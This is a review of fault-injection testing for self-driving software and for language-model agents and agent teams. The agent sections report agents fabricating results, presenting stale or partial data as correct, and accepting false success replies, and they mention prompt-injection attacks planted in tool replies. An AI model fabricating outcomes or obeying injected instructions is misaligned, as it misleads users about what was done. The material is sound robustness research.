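
Jha and colleagues based the network's arrows on the structure of the driving software. The car's picture of its surroundings influences the planner's raw commands, which influence the smoothed commands, which influence the car's motion. The network repeats this diagram for three successive time steps, with arrows from each step to the next. The team assumed that each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, and fitted the weights to data from baseline runs and runs with random faults.

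The search then works as follows:

1. Run the scenario without a fault and record all the variables at every step.
2. Pick a step and a fault, such as full throttle. Set the throttle to that value in the network and remove the arrows that lead into it.
3. Keep the recorded values of all variables that the throttle does not influence, and calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next step.
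4. Work out the new stopping distance from the equations of motion, and subtract it from the safe distance.
5. List the fault as critical if δ was positive in the recording and is zero or negative in the prediction.
6. Run every listed fault in the simulator to see whether it really causes a hazard.

Removing the arrows in step 2 prevents a false inference. In normal driving, the planner uses a lot of throttle when the road is clear, so high throttle is evidence of a clear road. An injected fault can open the throttle whatever is ahead, so if the arrows stayed in place, the result might wrongly suggest that the car was safe.

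### What DriveFI found

The team tested this method on Apollo in three simulated urban scenarios. It defined 41 types of fault, each setting one output of a software module to a wrong value, such as maximum braking or an obstacle that disappears. Each scenario had 2,400 scenes, one for each camera frame, so it had 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per run, testing them all would have taken 615 days per scenario.

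The network picked out 561 critical faults in less than four hours, and simulating them took about 54 hours more. Of these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, nearly always an accident involving a pedestrian. The four hours do not include producing the training data. To produce it, the team injected each fault used for training at least 20 times at random moments, which makes at least 820 runs, or about five days at nine minutes each. Even with that time included, the search took far less time than testing everything would have.

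The 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. They typically occurred when a pedestrian first appeared in the car's model of its surroundings or when the car started to brake. Losing the lane markings in a turn was dangerous if there was no vehicle ahead to follow. The throttle was the most common target, with 24% of the selected faults. One scenario had no critical faults because the other vehicles stayed in a different lane.

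### Was random injection really that much worse?

Jha and colleagues contrast these results with about 5,000 random experiments, which took several weeks and found no hazards. This is surprising if the random faults came from the same list, because 460 of the 98,400 faults were dangerous, so 5,000 random draws should include about 23 dangerous ones.

However, the 561 selected faults came from all three scenarios, which had 295,200 possible faults between them. That lowers the expected number of hits to about 8:

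5,000 × 460 / 295,200 ≈ 7.8.

The chance of finding none would still be only about 1 in 2,400, so bad luck is not a good explanation.

A better explanation is that the random experiments tested different things from the guided search. The 2,400 runs with flipped bits used NVIDIA's software on highways, whereas the guided search used Apollo in cities and set outputs to extreme values. If half of the other 2,600 random runs used Apollo and drew from the same list as the guided search, they would be expected to find only about two dangerous faults, and would find none 13% of the time. The comparison therefore does not show how much of DriveFI's success came from its guidance and how much from an easier target.

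The finding of no hazards also holds only for faults that last a single scene. When the team corrupted an output for 10 to 100 scenes in a row, starting at a random moment, some runs ended in a hazard.

The list of 98,400 faults per scenario allows a fairer estimate of how much the network helped. Of the faults it selected, 82% were dangerous. If it missed no dangerous faults, only 0.16% of all faults were dangerous, so choosing from its selection was about 500 times as productive as choosing at random. If it missed nine dangerous faults for each one it found, the advantage was still about 50-fold. The guidance helped a lot in either case, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because nobody measured how many dangerous faults the network missed.

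### Six kinds of false perception

DriveFI searches for individual faults, while Nascimento and colleagues compared categories of perception error in their 18,356 simulated crossings. The table shows the effect of each category compared with the baseline runs, in which the car's smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres.

| False perception | What the control software receives | Odds of a collision | Loss of distance |
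|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is missing | 5.2 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | All vehicles in a strip 40° to 60° wide are missing | 4.9 times | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | All positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times | 1.72 m |
| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times | 1.60 m |
| Latency | Old data | 1.8 times | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | All distances are wrong by the same random proportion | 1.5 times | 1.52 m |

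Five of the six categories clearly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, linear drift, had a significant effect only on distance. The 95% confidence interval for its collision odds runs from 0.7 to 2.7 times the baseline, so linear drift could be harmless or as dangerous as a phantom vehicle. The researchers ran only about 480 simulations with linear drift, too few to estimate such a rare outcome precisely.

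Nascimento and colleagues interpret the loss of distance as a hidden risk that could lead to collisions in tighter traffic. That may be right, but the 1.52-metre loss may have little to do with linear drift. In the conditions where corruption lasted for a whole run, the distance shrank by more, 1.73 metres on average, although only about one in five of those runs contained linear drift.

Effects also varied widely within the fault categories. Rotating all positions 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision to 7.2 times the baseline, whereas none of the four rotations to the left had a significant effect. Testing only left rotations would have made angular drift look harmless. The odds did not always increase with the width of the blind region: they were 3.4 times the baseline at 40°, 6.1 times at 50° and 5.3 times at 60°.

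All the runs used one junction in one simulator, with all the traffic coming from the left. The car's perception data came from the simulator's record of the vehicles, with some sensor error added, rather than from a trained detector. A planner that remembered vehicles for a second after they vanished might make missed detections much less dangerous. The ranking could also change if the study counted cars that never crossed. A phantom vehicle may keep a car waiting at the junction forever, which prevents a collision but is still a failure.

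### Guided search since DriveFI

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies of tools that search for dangerous traffic situations. Many of the studies used evolutionary algorithms. The tools mostly vary the traffic, the road or the weather around a working car. More recent studies apply similar searches to faults inside the car.

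*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a tool that searches for dangerous camera and lidar faults in Apollo. FADE starts with random settings for a fault, such as the size and angle of raindrops on the lens, and runs them in the simulator. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly selects the most harmful settings, mixes and alters them, and tests the new settings. FADE measures harm by how much closer the car came to a collision than in a baseline run of the same scenario, and by how far it strayed from its baseline path. It uses only scenarios that the car completes safely without a fault.

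The team tested each of 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults in 100 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. On average, a misaligned camera caused violations in fewer than 1 of the 100 scenarios, whereas a misaligned lidar caused them in 95. The car relies on the lidar for distances, so the camera cannot serve as a backup when the lidar is misaligned, although the lidar can compensate for a misaligned camera.

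Sensor fusion did not compensate for every camera fault. A broken lens caused violations in 34 scenarios. A shift in white balance made the car misclassify green lights as red, or yellow lights as green, and the other sensors could not correct this because only the camera detects colour.

FADE found more violations than random sampling when both tried the same number of fault settings, which is a fairer test than DriveFI had. But random sampling also found every type of lidar fault that could cause a violation. When dangerous faults are that common, a tester hardly needs a guided search to discover that a sensor is a weak point, though guidance can still help find more violations.

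Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, chose where to inject a fault separately from when to inject it. They flipped two bits in the weights of openpilot's neural network, which has more than 53 billion possible pairs. Their search took the 100 weights with the most influence on the network's accuracy, flipped bits in them one at a time, and kept the flips that pushed the planned path furthest in a dangerous direction. Rules then triggered the fault when the car was already close to another vehicle or to the edge of its lane, much as in the earlier openpilot study.

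The table shows how often the car got dangerously close to the vehicle ahead.

| How the team chose the bits | Random time | Dangerous moment |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all weights | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| From the 50 most influential weights | 0% | 0% |
| From the 20 most influential weights | 3% | 1.5% |
| By the guided search | 31% | 42.25% |

Choosing the right bits mattered much more than choosing the right moment. Good timing raised the rate from 31% to 42.25% for bits that had an effect and made no difference for the rest. The experiment probably understates how much timing matters, because the "random" times all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and getting close to the vehicle ahead.

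It may also overstate the value of the search. The other three methods flipped only sign bits, which reverses a weight's sign. The guided search could also flip exponent bits, which can make a weight many orders of magnitude larger. Random flips of exponent bits might have done better than 0.5%, and comparing the guided search with them would show how much the search itself contributed.

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies guided testing to simulated robots. It tested two types of control software on six object-handling tasks. The faults included swapping two objects in the instructions, delaying the commands to one arm, and letting go of an object before the other hand was ready. EAST rules out faults that make no sense for a task, spreads the tests over the remaining combinations of task, software and fault type, and checks whether each fault took effect. It tried all 74 combinations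 in every campaign and obtained valid evidence for 63.

With the same number of tests, EAST exposed safety problems at about the same rate as random sampling from valid faults, but its coverage was broader. In 82 runs the robot finished its task but violated a safety rule along the way, so a test that checked only whether it finished would have passed these runs.

Researchers have begun to use language models to write the tests. Abboush (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, used them to turn written safety requirements into fault tests for car software. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a model to add a given fault to an existing driving scenario. For a car with separate perception, planning and control modules, about 89% of the model's test programs compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a language model without this training. They estimate that using the model cuts preparation time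 by a factor of 72.

The generated tests gave roughly the same results as tests engineers had written by hand. With 10% of the camera frames missing, the car completed 62% of its overtaking manoeuvres in the generated tests and 55% in the handwritten ones, so the generated tests may have been slightly too easy.

These studies test more kinds of fault than DriveFI, and some make better comparisons with random testing or use real hardware. They also depend less on a simplified model of the car, because tools like FADE learn from the simulator's results as they run. However, these tools must run a simulation to check each guess, whereas DriveFI could reject a fault without simulating it.

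### When the model behind the search is wrong

A guided search can select harmless faults or reject dangerous ones. Simulating the selected faults reveals the harmless ones, which made up 101 of the 561 that DriveFI selected. But a dangerous fault that the search rejects will be missed unless someone also tests rejected faults.

DriveFI's assumptions suggest where to look for such faults. Its network predicts only one time step ahead, so it may miss an error that builds up over several seconds. It also assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, but real software has thresholds. A planner might brake fully once the estimated probability of a pedestrian reaches 50% and not at all below that, while the network would predict gentle braking on both sides of the threshold. DriveFI's equations of motion also leave out skidding, so they underestimate the stopping distance on ice.

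Safety potential covers the space in front of the car and beside it, but not behind. A false obstacle that makes the car brake suddenly shortens its stopping distance and therefore raises δ. If a lorry is following closely, the fault is dangerous, but DriveFI would count it as an improvement. None of the simulated scenarios had a vehicle behind the car, so they could not reveal this problem either.

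Zhao and colleagues found no forward hazards when they chose bits from the 50 most influential weights, even though influence seems a sensible guide to dangerous bits. They measured a weight's influence as (g × w)², where w is the weight and g is how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in it. Changing a weight can greatly affect average accuracy without pushing the car towards the vehicle ahead. The search began to find hazards when it measured the effect on the planned path directly.

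Testers can find out what a model misses by running a random sample of the faults it rejected. DriveFI's model rejected almost 295,000. If a random sample of 3,000 caused no hazards, the 3/n bound would put the share of dangerous faults among all the rejected ones below about 0.1%. That could still leave up to about 295 dangerous faults, more than half as many as the 460 that the search found. The sample would also take about 19 days to run on one computer.

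A faster check is to test every fault type in the scenes where the model predicted dangerous faults. DriveFI's 68 such scenes and 41 fault types give 2,788 faults, of which the team had already run 561. Running the other 2,227 would take about two weeks and would show how many dangerous faults the model missed in these scenes, though not whether it missed other dangerous scenes. It makes sense to spend part of the testing time on each check.

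Testers also need random tests to estimate how often faults cause harm. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the hazard rate was 42.25% for bits that the search chose because they were harmful, but 0.5% for random pairs of bits. Memory damage in a car is far more likely to affect a random pair. Testers can combine searching with random testing by giving every fault some chance of being selected and suspicious faults a higher chance. If they record these chances, they can weight the results to estimate the overall hazard rate.

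A search can find only the dangers that exist in its simulator, so the FADE team tried to reproduce some of its violations at a test site with a real car running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, put confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, the violations recurred in 60% of cases with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, about 80% with a misplaced or tilted lidar, and 92% with strong light.

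These rates suggest that most of the dangers were not artefacts of the simulator. But the experiment only used cases in which the simulated car had failed, so it could reveal false alarms but not missed dangers. To look for missed dangers, testers would also have to test the real car with faults that the simulated car had handled safely.

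## Testing language-model agents that use tools

An agent may act on a wrong tool reply for the rest of its task, whereas driving software soon discards a wrong sensor reading. The agent's model requests a tool by making a tool call. Software called the harness then runs the tool and adds its reply to the conversation. This loop repeats until the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

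The model can detect a fault only from the text that the harness adds to its context. If the triage assistant's booking tool fails, the model might get an error message, an empty reply or a confirmation that looks normal. It then has to retry, change the request, try another tool, or stop and tell the user.

| Fault | What the model receives | A safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message after a long wait | Check whether the action took effect before retrying |
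| Rate limit | A refusal because of too many requests | Wait, then retry |
| Changed format | A rejected call, or a reply with renamed fields | Look up the new format and correct the call |
| Stale data | A normal reply with old values | Check the date and look for a newer source |
| Wrong or partial data | A normal reply with false or missing content | Compare it with other information |
| False success | Confirmation of a change that never happened | Read the record back |

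### Loud and quiet faults

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests five agents on loud faults, which produce an explicit error, and quiet faults, which produce a reply that looks normal. The software records every tool reply in a clean run, then repeats the run with one reply changed. Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Fixed rules decide whether the agent passes. After a timeout, for example, the agent must report that the call failed and not invent a result, but it doesn't have to complete the task.

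The table shows how many tests each agent passed. The execution faults were timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed formats. The data-quality faults were stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty replies. The security faults included false claims and hidden instructions in tool replies.

| Agent | Execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
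| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before each action | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |
| All agents | 92% | 48% | 92% | 77% |

In one data-quality test, the user asked for India's current population. The fault replaced the current figure of about 1.43 billion with 1.21 billion from the 2011 census, and the tool's reply included the year. Three agents presented the old figure as current. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini gave the newer figure.

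The gap between 92% and 48% may partly reflect a difference in how hard the scenarios were. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios but took most of the execution scenarios from an existing benchmark. All the models except DeepSeek V4 Pro date from 2025 or earlier.

Kraishan found a similar gap with six other models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. The false-alarm rate was 26.8%, which makes the 58.8% look even worse. Adding a prompt instruction to check every result made no measurable difference.

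*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies what agents do with damaged data by scheduling faults in 2,100 runs with real files and databases. It sorts the final answers into correct answers, honest reports of failure and fabrications. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication and 22.2% in an honest report of failure. When a tool refused permission, the figures were 15.3% and 78.1%. The 38.3% is probably too low, because the partial-data fault left the tool's reply unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

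"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. It invented nothing, but it gave the user a wrong figure without warning. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. They had no error message to prompt another attempt.

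Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their evidence is thin, because fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. The choice of model clearly matters too, since fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

It is unclear how much reasoning helps. In the same study, removing the agents' written reasoning raised the fabrication rate by 8.3 percentage points. But when Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often.

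### Repairs for quiet faults

Retrying works well for some faults that produce an error message. When Mazumder and Lia gave the Llama agent an automatic retry, it passed all ten timeout tests instead of three. The retry didn't help with stale data, where the agent's score went from four to three, because there was no error message to trigger it.

The retry also raised the score on refused permissions from three to ten, probably because AgentCheck changes only one reply and the second call gets the tool's actual reply. Outside the test, a refusal would usually happen again. Some of the other gains may be due to chance. A filter for hidden instructions raised the score on server errors from five to ten, although the two have no obvious connection. In the main comparison, the same agent had passed eight of those tests without any protection.

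Another approach is to check the final answer. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model and a program that compared the answer with the tool replies. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the program would accept the $32,000, because the program recalculates totals from the rows the agent received. Detecting that error requires outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

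Agents often use bad data even after a warning. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a warning still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. This fell to 18.2% when the prompt allowed them to answer "cannot be determined". Enforcing the check in the harness worked better, cutting wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% for seven open models and from 70.2% to 0.5% for three frontier models. However, the protected agents gave fewer answers. At a fault rate of 25%, they answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

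### Brief faults and lasting faults

Two benchmarks give very different impressions of how well agents cope with faults, mainly because the faults last for different lengths of time.

*ReliabilityBench* measures R(k, ε, λ), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs when the tester has changed the wording of the task by an amount ε and injected faults with intensity λ. Its 1,280 runs covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping, and used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Ordinary code checked the outcome, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed reservation.

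Rewording the tasks lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Faults in about 17.5% of tool calls lowered the success rate by 7.5 points for a simple agent and by 10 points for one that reflected on its failures before trying again. *ReliabilityBench* suggests that reflection may amplify the effect of faults. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting agent from 35 of 52, but this difference could be due to chance.

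The ranking of individual faults is even less certain. Agents failed in one of 80 runs with only timeouts (98.75% success), two of 80 with only partial replies (97.5%) and five of 80 with only rate limits (93.75%). If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, a split at least as uneven as one to five would still occur by chance about 21% of the time.

In this benchmark, each call independently has a 17.5% chance of an injected fault. Two calls in a row are both faulty only about 3% of the time, so retrying usually works.

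To choose the faults in MCP-Injector, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools for agents. A language model sorted the threads by the type and duration of the failure, and people checked a sample of 117. About 70% of the reported failures were explicit errors. In the resulting mix of faults, 91.3% were permanent, meaning that they last for the whole run.

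The experiment combined two models, three agent frameworks, 25 tasks and three conditions, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

The drop was this large partly because the faults were severe. A permanent fault affected every tool from the first call onwards. About two thirds of the planned mix was permanent explicit errors, which left the agent no way to do the task with its tools. The grading also penalised honesty. One agent scored zero after explaining that its map search was unavailable and offering another approach. The mix probably contains too many permanent faults, since people are more likely to report a problem that keeps happening. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe it as a stress test, and it should not be used to estimate how often agents fail in normal use.

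### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues also claim that a larger model is no more tolerant of faults. They compared gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two models from the same family with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. To separate fault tolerance from general ability, they divided each model's score with faults by its score without them. The larger model's ratio was lower by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 lower to 0.37 higher. The average score with faults was only about 0.4 of the fault-free score, so an interval this wide means that either model could be much more tolerant than the other.

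The larger model finished fewer of the runs with faults than the smaller model did (91.1% against 95.6%), but it also finished fewer of the runs without faults (96.9% against 99.1%). Faults lowered the larger model's completion rate by 5.8 points and the smaller model's by 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the larger model finished a run with faults, its answers scored higher on average than the smaller model's (3.68 against 3.26).

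The experiment was also unlikely to reveal a benefit of size. The two models scored almost the same without faults, and a better model can do little when every tool call fails. The larger model also received more faults per run, 4.6 compared with 3.9. The study found no evidence that size helps, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered correctly in 33.0% of runs with faults, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 18.9%. The larger model also fabricated less. It may handle faults better, or it may simply be better at the tasks. Only a comparison with each model's fault-free score would separate these explanations.

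A better model probably helps most when the agent can find out whether an earlier action worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied agents that repeated an action by mistake, such as making the same payment twice. When the agent could find out whether the action had worked, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. When an action took effect late or the system delivered a request twice, the model accounted for 8% and the design of the tool for 81%.

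### Damage inside the model

A hardware fault in the model can last longer than most tool faults. In the bit-flip runs by Rubey and colleagues, the agent used the same damaged weight to choose its actions, read the replies and look for mistakes, so a retry could not remove the fault.

The agents still recovered from some errors, because the tools kept working. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, two Qwen models completed the task in about a quarter of the faulted runs that contained a malformed tool call. Sometimes the agent noticed that nothing had changed and sent a corrected call. In other runs, it compared its call with the tool's description and fixed the format. A third model, Granite 4.1, recovered in only 3.3% of such runs. No agent recovered after repeating a single token up to the output limit, because the benchmark then ended the run.

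Some of the errors that the study attributes to the damaged weight probably had other causes. One Qwen model made malformed calls in 61.4% of its faulted runs, and damage to a single random weight among 27 billion could hardly cause them that often. The study does not report the rate for clean runs.

Average results can hide a dangerous fault. Across many random faults, the success rate of attacks through hidden instructions barely changed for Qwen3.6-27B, from 32.7% to 32.5%. The team then chose one fault that had led to a successful attack and repeated the whole benchmark with it. The attack success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks set in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks, so measuring only task success would have missed the problem.

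### How the error message reaches the model

An agent's response to a fault also depends on where the error message appears in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error and change the call as the message indicates after a fixable one. If it cannot fix the error, such as a refused permission, it should stop and tell the user.

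Five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors when the error message was in its usual place, inside the tool's reply. The team then added a note that described the failed call and stated the right next step. One version removed the failed call from the conversation, while another kept it and put the note in a new user message after the call.

This choice had a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B. After an error it could not fix, the model correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original message. It stopped in 2% when the failed call was removed, and in 100% when the call was kept and the note was in a new message. The two notes had identical wording. Most other models showed little difference between the two versions.

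The researchers then tested the note in a new message to a coding agent that needed data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note and in 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a file of made-up results. The number of runs is small. Because the note told the agent what to do, the experiment measures how well the agent follows advice rather than how well it diagnoses a fault.

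A tester who injects an error message should therefore copy the real one exactly, including its place in the conversation. The advice in the note also needs testing. Woo and colleagues told agents that retrying after a temporary failure should succeed. Retrying is safe when an agent is reading a guideline, but it could create a duplicate when the agent is booking an appointment.

### Actions with an uncertain result

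Suppose the booking tool makes an appointment, but its reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, it may book twice. If it always treats a lost reply as success, it will be wrong whenever the booking failed. If it stops, nobody knows whether the patient has an appointment.

A common safeguard is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The harness can attach a unique key to each booking, and the tool can ignore a second request with the same key. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested whether this is enough by interrupting actions at chosen points and using a separate log in the target system to record what actually happened. Xu used 96 recorded model responses instead of calling a model during each run, so the results are about the harness, not the model's decisions.

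In 200 known crash and repeated-request trials, a system with all the safeguards repeated no actions, while three simpler systems repeated 117 each. Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the harness queries the target system after a crash to check whether the action took effect. The key still prevented duplicates in these trials, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the harness could not determine whether the action had happened.

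A test for duplicate actions can miss them if it tries only some kinds of action. When Xu dropped the reply, the simple systems duplicated all 16 new alerts but none of the 17 changes to a case's status. The target system accepted a status change only if the case still had its old status, so it rejected the second request.

Because of the safeguards, the full system handled about one seventh as many actions per second in normal operation as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if it had a saved record of the evidence, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. These results come from 24 constructed cases and a target system that Xu built, so both figures could be quite different elsewhere.

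*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found a similar benefit from keys with live agents. When an action took effect late, keys lowered the duplicate rate from 61% to 9%. Letting agents look up the result was worse than no lookup if the record lagged behind. Presumably the agent saw no booking, concluded that the first attempt had failed and booked again.

### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

A false report of success can also make it hard for the tester to tell whether the agent ignored evidence. Suppose the booking tool returns a success message without booking anything, and the agent tells the patient that the appointment is confirmed. The tester later finds that the agent looked at the calendar, which showed no appointment. The agent may have looked only after it told the patient, so the tester can't conclude from the lookup alone that it ignored the evidence.

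*SSCBench* measures this order of events. It uses customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with 30 cases for each of four faults:

- ReturnDate changes the date of a return flight so that it falls before the outbound flight.
- PaySource returns the wrong type of payment method.
- ItemOption changes an option of an ordered item, such as its colour.
- WriteEffect blocks a change to a reservation but still returns a success message.

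The tests covered five models: DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They injected faults only in cases that the same model had first solved without one. This gave 1,191 runs with an injected fault, and the fault took effect in all but two.

For each run, the researchers identified when the false information reached the agent (T_F), when enough evidence to contradict it had appeared in the conversation (T_E), and when the agent first used the affected fact in a message or tool call (T_S). The evidence arrives in time if T_E < T_S and too late if T_S < T_E. If it never appears, T_E is infinite. An agent adopts the fault if it treats the false information as true at any point after T_F.

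Information counts as evidence against a false reply only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as that reply and the fault has not altered it. It must also concern the same item and request, and be enough to contradict the reply given what the agent already knows. For example, a list of a product's colours does not show that an order contains the wrong colour until the agent knows which version the customer bought.

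The researchers included only cases in which an agent could have found the evidence in time through normal steps, though whether it did depended on the run. The table shows the results for WriteEffect, with one run of each model on each case.

| When the evidence appeared | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 | 30% |
| After first use | 27 | 27 | 100% |
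| Never | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| Total | 141 | 101 | 72% |

The agents adopted the fault in 101 runs, and in 44 of these they eventually saw evidence that the reservation had not changed. In 27 of the 44, the evidence appeared only after the agent had used the false information, so it could not have prevented the mistake. By the end of 26 of those 27 runs, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim. Only the other 17 runs support the claim that agents ignored the evidence, and in 14 of them the agent still endorsed the false claim at the end.

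A tester who says an agent ignored the evidence therefore has to show that valid evidence was in the conversation before the agent first used the false information, and that the agent relied on the false information anyway. The tester should calculate the rate only from runs in which the evidence arrived in time. Here that rate is 17 of 57, or 30%, compared with 72% for all runs.

Even the 30% is weak evidence about most of the models, because at least 13 of the 17 runs came from DeepSeek Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs, but it failed to check and never saw the evidence, so these runs don't show how it would have treated a contradiction. A harness that automatically reads the reservation back would give the evidence to an agent that fails to check, but it would not help one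 that disregards what it reads.

A small detail of the interface can determine whether agents check. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back. The number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to zero, and the number that adopted the fault rose from 76 to 115.

ReturnDate provides much stronger evidence that agents overlook contradictions. The false return date appeared in the same reply as the outbound date, so the agents always had the information they needed to spot the contradiction in time. They adopted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

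## Testing teams of language-model agents

In a team of agents, one agent's mistake or one damaged message can mislead agents that are working properly. How far the error spreads depends partly on the team's topology, meaning which agents pass information to which others.

Suppose a doctors' practice asks a team of agents to invite its patients over 65 for a vaccination, except those allergic to the vaccine. One agent writes a plan but omits the rule about allergies, and another searches the patient records and makes a list. The table shows who could notice the omission in four types of team.

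| Team | How information moves | Who could notice the missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | From planner to worker to checker to sender | The checker, if it has the original request as well as the plan |
| Hierarchical | A supervisor gives orders to workers and receives their results | The supervisor, unless it misread the request at the start |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages with one another | Any agent that has read the request |
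| Closed-loop | A critic compares the list with the request and returns it for correction | The critic, which can also get the list corrected |

An agent can notice the missing rule only if it has the original request, and even then it may not. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team building a file-transfer program. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request but added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these were accepted in the next review.

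In 851 records of teams at work, Liu and colleagues found that agents in layered pipelines were unusually likely to withhold or ignore information. Teams with a central agent more often had problems with checking. Differences between the software systems could explain part of this pattern, but the researchers report similar results in 408 runs that used the same software for every team structure.

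### Fifteen faults in three teams

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, present a tool that injects 15 types of fault in three ways.

| Method | Faults |
|---|---|
| Changing a prompt | Conflicting roles, an order to trust another agent blindly, contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
| Rewriting an agent's output or history | An unworkable plan, missing key information, invented facts, the wrong tool, wrong values in a tool call, a malformed tool call, lost memory, an over-compressed context |
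| Rerouting messages | Messages that return to their sender, many copies of one message, messages to the wrong agents |

They tested three existing teams, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3:

- MetaGPT is a sequential software team whose agents can all read a shared pool of messages. It solved 99% of 164 programming problems with GPT-5 and 89% with DeepSeek-V3 when there were no faults.
- Table-Critic is a closed-loop team in which a judge sends wrong answers back for correction. It answered 87% and 78% of 400 questions about tables correctly.
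- Camel consists of two agents that take turns, one giving instructions and one carrying them out. It completed only 38% and 33% of 251 online shopping tasks.

The main measure is the robustness score, which is the share of tasks the team solves without a fault that it still solves when the fault is injected. This equals one minus the clean-conditional loss.

Jia and colleagues report that closed loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused linear teams to collapse. This figure seems to be a difference between robustness scores. With an unworkable plan, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3, a gap of about 45 percentage points. The gap was smaller with GPT-5, where MetaGPT kept 55.9%. The teams also did different tasks, and writing a program may depend more on a good plan than answering a question about a table does. Running MetaGPT's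 programming tasks with and without a critic would test the loop more fairly.

Each task also ran only once per condition, so chance contributes to the losses, probably most of all for Camel.

When a fault removed key information from a message, Camel kept about 67% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept over 90%. A plausible explanation is that MetaGPT's agents could find the missing information in the shared pool. There was no intact copy to find when the fault changed the user's request. In one example, an instruction to sort by revenue became an instruction to organise the data appropriately, and no agent could know what the user had wanted without asking. A critic can also do little if it checks the answer against the same damaged request. With vague or contradictory instructions, MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes and Table-Critic kept 17% to 41%.

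Jia and colleagues sort the ways in which teams coped with faults into four tiers:

- Mechanism: the team's structure corrects the error, as when a critic returns an answer or the software retries a failed tool call.
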